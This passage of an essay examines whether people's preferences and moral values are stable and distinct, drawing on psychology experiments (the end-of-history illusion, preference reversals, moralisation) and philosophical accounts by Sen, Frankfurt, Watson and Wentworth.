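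People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how their personality, values or favourite things had changed over the past ten years, and others how they expected these to change over the next ten. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change over the next ten years than 40-year-olds remembered from the past ten. The same gap appeared at every age, although for values it was smaller among older people. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

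The researchers did not follow anyone for ten years, so the gap could arise because people remember changing more than they did. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the personality results with a panel study and asked about things that are easier to remember, such as a favourite food or a best friend.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose a woman rates adventure at 4 and will be equally likely to rate it at 3 or 5 in ten years. If she has to name one number, 4 is a sensible prediction, even though it implies no change and her rating is certain to change by a point. A yes-or-no question about favourites has the same problem. If everyone correctly believes there is a 40 per cent chance that their favourite food will change, everyone can reasonably answer that it won't, and 40 per cent of them will be wrong.

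Another result is harder to explain this way. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago today. Someone who allowed for a 40 per cent chance of losing interest should have offered less. People do seem to overestimate how long some of their tastes will last, but the gap in the ratings is not a good measure of the size of this error.

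### Do people have the preferences they report?

All these studies assume that people already have a preference when a researcher asks about it, but many psychologists think people often construct one in order to answer. Kanwal and Tran review this work in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) because they are concerned about AI systems that influence what people want. One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were the same.

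Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more troubling inconsistency in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

The bets are worth nearly the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough for the odds. They found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted in their experiments.

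This kind of inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose a woman values a safer bet at $4 and a riskier one at $6, but would rather have the safer one. A trader can buy the safer bet from her for $4, sell her the riskier one for $6, and then offer to swap it for the safer one. She accepts, and ends up with the bet she started with and $2 less. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through trades like this in 1990 and found that most soon stopped reversing their preferences. So people can learn to be consistent about bets when inconsistency costs them money. We can't tell from this which of their two original preferences was the real one, or whether they had a real one.

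Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy various products at that price, and then the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so they had a clear idea of which product was better even though they didn't have one of what either was worth.

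Later studies suggest that the original effect was unusually large. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found a similar effect in Sweden in 2010, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects in 2012. Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated another of Ariely's experiments, which tested how much people would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and also found a smaller effect. When Maniadis and others pooled the research in 2021, the average effect was moderate. An arbitrary number can probably shift what people will pay, but we shouldn't assume that it normally triples the amount.

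### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let each choose one of two to keep. When they rated the appliances again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have usually explained this by cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable about having turned down a good toaster, so they persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

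Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for a toaster and 6 for a radio, but because of small errors she rates both at 6.5. She chooses the toaster because she does like it more, even though her first ratings didn't show it. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be 7 and 6. The gap between her ratings has grown from zero to one point, although she likes each item as much as before.

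Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate every item twice before choosing. By the second rating, the scores of the items they later chose and rejected had already moved apart. Researchers have since used such groups to subtract the false part of the effect. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman found across these studies that choosing still affected how much people liked the items. Kanwal and Tran note that choices change preferences most often when the preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with.

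### Fixed tastes and learned ones

Preference reversals are a problem for the fixed tastes that Stigler and Becker proposed, because prices, incomes and skills don't change in the few minutes between choosing a bet and naming a price for it. Defenders of fixed tastes could call the reversals mistakes, and Chu and Chu's experiment suggests that some are. But someone who overpays for a keyboard because of her social security number may never discover her mistake.

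The experiments don't show that people invent all their preferences when asked. If people made up their values afresh for every survey, a Dutch woman's answers in 2008 would not have helped to predict her answers in 2020. The experiments mostly involve unfamiliar bets, the price of unfamiliar goods, or two things that people like about equally. Manheim expects accidents to matter under the same conditions. Most people have far more experience of being safe or bored than of pricing a trackball, and that experience gives them a stable basis for answering questions about safety or boredom.

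A value can be stable without being innate. American shoppers who moved to another state kept some of their learned preference for their old brands for decades. A learning account must still explain why people change less as they get older. A constant learning rate would not explain it, because each new experience would move a person's values the same fraction of the way towards its lesson at any age. If people instead average over everything they have experienced, one bad year moves a 20-year-old a twentieth of the way towards its lesson and a 60-year-old only a sixtieth. Malmendier and Nagel's investors were in between, giving recent years more weight than a simple average would.

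Older people may also change less because less in their lives is new. They move house less often and have usually settled into a job and a circle of friends. Researchers could test this explanation against the weight of past experience by comparing people who emigrate at 60 with people who emigrate at 25. If the older emigrants' values change as much as the younger ones', their stable surroundings had been keeping their values stable. If they change much less, the weight of past experience is the better explanation.

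## Whether moral values differ from preferences

Schwartz's questionnaires measure concern for other people's welfare and love of excitement on the same scale. Manheim attributes much of the variety in both to accidents that matter once people have met their basic needs. One commenter on his essay objected that a difference in values need not be a moral matter. If one person likes olives and another likes cheese, each can eat what they like.

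Manheim replied that he doubted anyone could clearly separate preferences from moral values, given how varied people's value systems have been. He said moral values seem to follow the same pattern anyway. Most people start from an intuition that life is good, but they disagree about how much the lives of dogs, old people or criminals should count, and he thought much of this disagreement was noise. Even small differences of this kind can change which choice someone favours. Suppose a new way of farming would save one human life and kill a million more chickens. Someone who gives chickens no weight will favour it, but someone who values a chicken's life at a hundred-thousandth of a person's will count the chickens as ten human lives and oppose it.

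The commenter answered that there is a clear distinction within each value system. People who violate a moral value are considered bad, while people who go against some other value may be considered irrational or foolish. For example, a woman who spends her savings on lottery tickets is foolish, but if she spends her neighbour's savings, she is a thief. This test depends on how people respond to a violation, so two societies can disagree about which values are moral while both distinguishing moral values from other values. The variety that Manheim mentions therefore doesn't show that the distinction doesn't exist.

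### A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke

Economists and philosophers have proposed several other ways to divide up what people want. We can apply them to a man who enjoys cigarettes, smokes only when alone, and wishes he didn't want to smoke.

The economist John Harsanyi gave each person two rankings of the options. Subjective preferences are the ones people actually have, selfish ones included. Ethical preferences are the ones they have when they consider everyone impartially, as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people involved. From that position, they prefer whatever gives the highest average

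(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where u₁ to uₙ are the benefits to each of the n people.

Suppose smoking in a shared office is worth 4 to the smoker and −2 to each of his three colleagues. The average is (4 − 6) / 4 = −0.5, so he has a subjective preference for smoking there and an ethical preference against it. When he smokes alone, only his own benefit enters the average, and impartiality gives him no reason to stop. His conflict is between two things he wants for himself, so the distinction between subjective and ethical preferences can't represent it. Harsanyi later drew a distinction that fits the smoker better, between the preferences people show in their behaviour and the "true" preferences they would have if they were well informed and thinking carefully.

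The economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi had made an advance, but objected that the two rankings give people no way to choose when the rankings conflict (*Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen also complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, duties and behaviour. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

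Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that he would have taken the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, which means acting on a principle even though it leaves him worse off.

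Commitment is close to what most people mean by acting on a moral value, but the smoker may have no such commitment and may want to quit only to live longer. Sen's other proposal, that people also rank the possible rankings of their options, describes him better. He ranks smoking above not smoking but would rather have the opposite ranking.

Including such wishes could make a description of someone's values much longer. If the smoker's options are a cigarette, nicotine gum and nothing, he can rank them in six ways without ties, and he could put those six rankings in 720 orders. Specifying one ranking of the options takes about 2.6 bits, while specifying one ranking of the rankings takes about 9.5. But few people have such a complete view of what they would like to want. Sen proposed ranking the rankings to express moral judgements, but the smoker can use the same method to express concern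 for his lungs.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed a similar idea in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. A person with a second-order volition goes further and wants a particular desire to move them to act.

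Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also want to refrain, but doesn't care which of his desires wins. The smoker is like the first addict. But Frankfurt added in a footnote that a second-order volition, such as wanting the desire to refrain to win, is only a preference and need not express a moral view. A person can form one for any reason or without much thought.

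Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order desires are just more desires. If the smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to act on that desire, we still need a reason to regard one of these wants as more truly his own. He could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to first-order ones. Frankfurt argued that a person can commit himself to one desire so decisively that no further question arises, but Watson thought it was arbitrary to stop there.

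Watson instead separated valuing from desiring. People's values are the principles and ends they would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Their desires can arise independently of these values. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child without seeing anything good in doing so. Similarly, the smoker desires a cigarette but values his health.

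Values and preferences are not always so separate. Watson pointed out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and would feel a loss if the appetite disappeared. A smoker who considers a cigarette after dinner one of the pleasures of life might value the craving itself. A feeling can also resemble a moral value without being one in Watson's sense. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about it after deciding that it is justified.

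*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson only moves the problem from desires to values, because we would need a reason to trust the judgements people make when calm. In *Free Will*, Watson acknowledged a related difficulty. Someone could calmly endorse values a government had drilled into him, and neither Frankfurt's account nor Watson's own explains what is wrong with that.

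These accounts help separate what the smoker endorses from what he merely wants, but endorsing a value doesn't make it moral. If he smokes alone, most people would think him unwise rather than immoral.

### Rules that a teacher can change

The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied how children distinguish moral rules from other rules. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked children about harmful acts, such as hitting another child, and about breaches of convention, such as calling a teacher by her first name. They asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if the school had no rule against it. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong but that a school could change its rule about names. The children explained that hitting was wrong because it hurt the victim, while using a teacher's first name was wrong because there was a rule against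 it.

Turiel's colleague Larry Nucci asked Amish and Mennonite children a similar question. They thought it would be all right to work on a Sunday if God had made no rule against it, but most thought hitting would be wrong even without such a rule.

Researchers in this tradition also found that children regard some choices, such as whom to have as friends, as nobody else's business. The researchers class risks that people take only with their own health as matters of prudence, which would include smoking when alone. If they are right, people recognise a moral rule by several signs that go together: it concerns harm, fairness or rights, it applies everywhere, and no authority can cancel it.

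Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias challenged this account in 1993. They interviewed 360 adults and children, from richer and poorer backgrounds, in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia. They asked about stories in which people did something offensive that seemed to harm nobody. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up an old national flag and uses the pieces to clean her bathroom.

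University students in Philadelphia mostly thought that acts such as a family eating its dog were up to the people who did them. People in poorer groups, especially in Brazil, were more likely to think that someone should stop or punish the family, and that eating one's dog would be wrong in any country. Many thought so even though they agreed that nobody had been harmed. Social class made more difference than country did. So people can treat a rule as moral without basing it on harm. Both groups still distinguished moral rules from personal choices, but they disagreed about which of the two applied to eating the dog.

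Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people always treat rules against harm as universal. In an online survey, about half the participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, but very few thought it would be acceptable now. Participants were also much more willing to accept rough treatment of soldiers in training if the Pentagon had approved it.

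Critics such as Paulo Sousa replied that participants may have thought the treatment was less unjust in those settings, rather than that an authority had made an injustice acceptable. An instructor who hurts volunteers to prepare them for capture may not be wronging them. But if people can always redescribe a harm in this way, it is hard to say what evidence would count against Turiel's theory.

Turiel's signs of a moral rule therefore don't always occur together. The commenter's test requires less and still works in these cases, because someone can blame an officer who whips a sailor today and excuse one who did it in 1707.

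### Moral conviction and offers of money

Researchers can also let participants decide which issues are moral. Linda Skitka and her colleagues ask people how closely their opinion on an issue connects to their core moral beliefs. Two people may oppose a nuclear power station equally strongly, one because she thinks it is wrong to leave dangerous waste for future generations and the other because it would spoil his view.

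In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that moral conviction predicted people's behaviour even after controlling for how extreme, important and certain an opinion was. People with more moral conviction about an issue were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend or neighbour, and they sat farther away from a person they thought disagreed. Groups that discussed a moralised issue found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling it. This suggests that a moral value is more than a strong preference, since someone who loves opera intensely can live contentedly next door to someone who hates it.

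Attitudes also seem to be more stable over time when people see them as moral, as Andrew Luttrell and LaCount Togans reported in 2021. Measurement error could explain part of such a difference if people report their moral opinions more reliably than their other opinions. People may also come to regard an opinion as moral because they have held it for a long time.

The Greeks who told Darius that no sum would persuade them to eat their fathers were refusing to treat the matter as a preference with a price. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested how people respond to such offers by presenting hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required a compromise, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants considered the value at stake sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any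 benefit.

Participants who held land as a sacred value reacted with more anger, and more support for violence, when the researchers added a material benefit to the deal. If land were only a preference, adding money should have made the deal more acceptable to them. They reacted less angrily when the other side also gave up something it considered sacred, although this brought them no material gain.

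The deals were hypothetical, and people have a good reason to say they would never sell, since admitting to a price would weaken their position. Their response to the other side's sacrifice also suggests that they will sometimes trade one sacred value for another. And an offer of money can offend people even when no sacred value is involved, so a bad reaction to payment is a sign of a moral value but not proof of one. For example, a man who enjoys cooking for a friend may be hurt if she leaves $50 on the table, because she has treated him like a waiter.

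### Preferences that become moral

People can also turn a preference into a moral value, a process the psychologist Paul Rozin called moralisation. In 1997, Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided more kinds of animal food. The researchers had also expected them to like meat less, but the two groups liked it about equally.

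That last result suggests that holding a moral value doesn't always change a person's tastes. A moral vegetarian who still likes bacon is like the smoker, except that she would feel guilty about giving in. But the study compared different people at one time, so disgust may have followed from their moral views, or people who were already disgusted by meat may have found the moral arguments more convincing.

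In one of three studies, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2019) tracked students through a university course about the suffering of farm animals. Students were more likely to come to see eating meat as a moral issue if they felt emotions such as guilt or disgust when they thought about it, and if they connected it with moral principles they already held. They did not need a new basic value to make this change. For example, someone who already thinks cruelty is wrong can come to object morally to eating bacon by learning how farmers keep pigs.

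Smoking also became a moral issue in the United States. For much of the twentieth century, Americans mostly treated it as a pleasure or a bad habit. Then researchers showed that smoke also harms bystanders, and the Surgeon General published a report on this in 1986. People who already believed that it was wrong to hurt others now had a reason to blame smokers. In 1999, Rozin and Leher Singh reported that Americans who disapproved of smoking on moral grounds also tended to find it disgusting. This disgust may extend to smoking that harms no bystanders, so a man who smokes alone may now feel ashamed as well as unwise.

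Rozin and his colleagues argued that once a preference becomes a moral value, governments and other institutions help to enforce it. Many governments have banned smoking in restaurants, for example, but none has banned coriander just because some people dislike the taste. They also argued that parents pass on moral values to their children more effectively than preferences, though twin studies give some reason to doubt this.

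### Yearning and goodness

In November 2025, the researcher John Wentworth proposed a different division, between values and goodness, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He argued that a person's values are, roughly, whatever produces a feeling of yearning when they imagine it. His own include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work internally. He described goodness as the messages people spread about what others should value.

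Wentworth thought these messages spread for several reasons. "Don't steal" helps people trust one another, so everyone has a reason to teach it. Rules about cleanliness come mainly from people who are easily disgusted. Rules about obeying one's elders make children easier to manage, and other messages serve political purposes. The messages as a whole often don't match what people yearn for, and nobody designed them to. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men but may become ashamed or lonely.

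Wentworth did not advise people to ignore goodness. Someone who followed only momentary feelings might lose friends, run out of money or go to prison. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he compared his position with that of an atheist who thinks theft should be illegal but doesn't accept everything in the Bible. He argued that people can keep the useful rules without accepting the rest.

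Byrnes replied that Wentworth had left out social norms that people make their own. He described a 12-year-old girl who loves wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants because the older teenagers she admires do. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. She also has a private way of arranging her pillows at night that she didn't learn from anyone. Her taste in clothes came from other people, as her parents' advice did, but she feels it as strongly as her preference for how the pillows are arranged.

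Wentworth agreed that such a taste could be a real value. If the clothes themselves produce the yearning, it doesn't matter where she got the idea. If she feels only anxiety, or a wish for people to like her, she doesn't value the clothes, though she may value being liked.

This makes the origin of a want irrelevant to whether it is a value, which weakens the original contrast. Another commenter complained that Wentworth had defined values by how they feel and goodness by where it comes from, so many things could belong to both groups, just as a laptop can run Unix.

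The definition of values has its own problem. One commenter considered helping sick friends one of his values, but felt only annoyance, not yearning, when he imagined taking groceries to one. In Watson's terms, he valued helping without desiring it. Wentworth could say that the man yearns for his friend to recover, but someone who keeps a promise to a person he dislikes may not yearn for either the act or its result.

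Another critic asked how Wentworth would distinguish a heroin addict from the gay man. Both yearn for something their society condemns, so on Wentworth's definitions they have the same conflict. But the critic thought the addict is right that he wants to be rid of his desire, while someone who has learned to hate his sexuality may be wrong about what he wants to want. The same question applies to the smoker, whose wish to stop wanting cigarettes might come from concern for his health or from other people's disapproval.

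In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes explains why moral values and preferences are hard to tell apart. He thinks people have an innate drive that makes it rewarding when friends and people they admire think well of them. Imagining their approval gives a weaker version of the reward, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as an addiction, and the reverse if they admire readers.

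If Byrnes is right, what people want to want also depends heavily on what others admire. That would make it harder to use Frankfurt's second-order desires to separate a person's own values from the social ones. But the mechanism is speculative, and Byrnes doesn't claim that approval determines everything people endorse.

A reader asked how this drive could explain why people punish those who break a norm, since the first person to punish dishonesty would have no reason to expect approval for it. Byrnes answered that punishment could begin with an ordinary clash of preferences. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth persuades their parents to buy sushi, Alice may get angry with Beth. Other people learn from such cases that anger at an act is a sign of caring about it. Later, Carol can impress Doris, who loves honesty, by getting angry with a liar. The same process could attach blame to harmless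 things such as unfashionable trousers, so blame may sometimes start from a mere preference.

Wei Dai raised the harder case of a sadist who takes great pleasure in torturing animals, although his parents and everyone else have taught him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's definitions, the sadist values torture, and he should follow the rule against it only when that helps him torture more animals in the long run. Dai thought many people would reject this conclusion and that Wentworth was too confident in the ideas that led to it.

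Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. He thought people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one true standard. Another reader agreed that the sadist values torture, but said his own values gave him a reason to stop the sadist.

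This reply shows that people who hold Wentworth's view can oppose cruelty. But they can't say that the sadist is making a mistake, which is part of what many people mean when they call torture wrong. Dai thought that yearnings and social teaching could both be sources of a person's real values, and that he would need to do much more philosophy to learn which of them to keep. Until then, he wanted to avoid doing anything that might turn out to be a moral atrocity.

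### Does moral variety need its own explanation?

If Manheim is right that there is no clear line between moral values and preferences, whatever produces different tastes in food could also produce different views about animals. Research on moralisation partly supports him, since avoiding meat is a preference for one person and a moral value for another. But it also suggests that people treat a value differently once they consider it moral. Someone who avoids meat for her health has little reason to mind what her neighbours eat. Even if accident or taste explains how a rule began, we would still have to explain why people start to apply it to others.

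Manheim's critic thought that moral rules exist because people's wants conflict. A group needs no rule when everyone can satisfy their wants separately, but when those wants compete, publicly known standards make the group better off. For example, societies short of food have rules about who may eat what, and societies with plenty of food need fewer such rules. On this view, moral rules should vary with circumstances. Accidents can still matter, as with the fishermen's two ways of sharing a catch, but they affect whole villages more than individuals.

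Moral vegetarianism is hard for this account to explain, because it has spread in some of the best-fed societies in history. Manheim can explain it more easily, since he expects disagreement to grow with abundance. The critic could answer that the conflict is now between people and animals, but animals can't agree to a rule or punish anyone for breaking it.

Turiel's account suggests that a basic concern with harm and fairness is widely shared. People in many societies praise similar forms of cooperation, which might also suggest this. Much of the variety in moral values would then come from conventions and from beliefs about facts, such as whether fish feel pain. Haidt, Koller and Dias's interviews imply that basic moral concerns vary too, because people who agreed that nobody was harmed still disagreed about whether the act was wrong.

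Researchers also disagree about where the capacity for norms comes from. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms people use to learn local rules, follow them and punish those who break them. Many theorists think people inherit mechanisms specialised for this. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that an account based on cultural evolution fits the evidence better. Both views are compatible with different communities teaching different norms, so the dispute is more about why people have norms at all than about why norms vary.

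Wentworth's division calls for two explanations, one for what people yearn for and one for which messages spread. Byrnes's approval drive connects the two, because it can turn a message into a yearning. If Dai is right that people can be wrong about their real values, an explanation of why moral values vary would also have to include mistakes. People don't usually think their tastes can be mistaken. A woman who comes to like olives at 40 won't conclude that she was wrong to dislike them at 20, but a slave owner who frees his slaves may well conclude that he was wrong to keep them.
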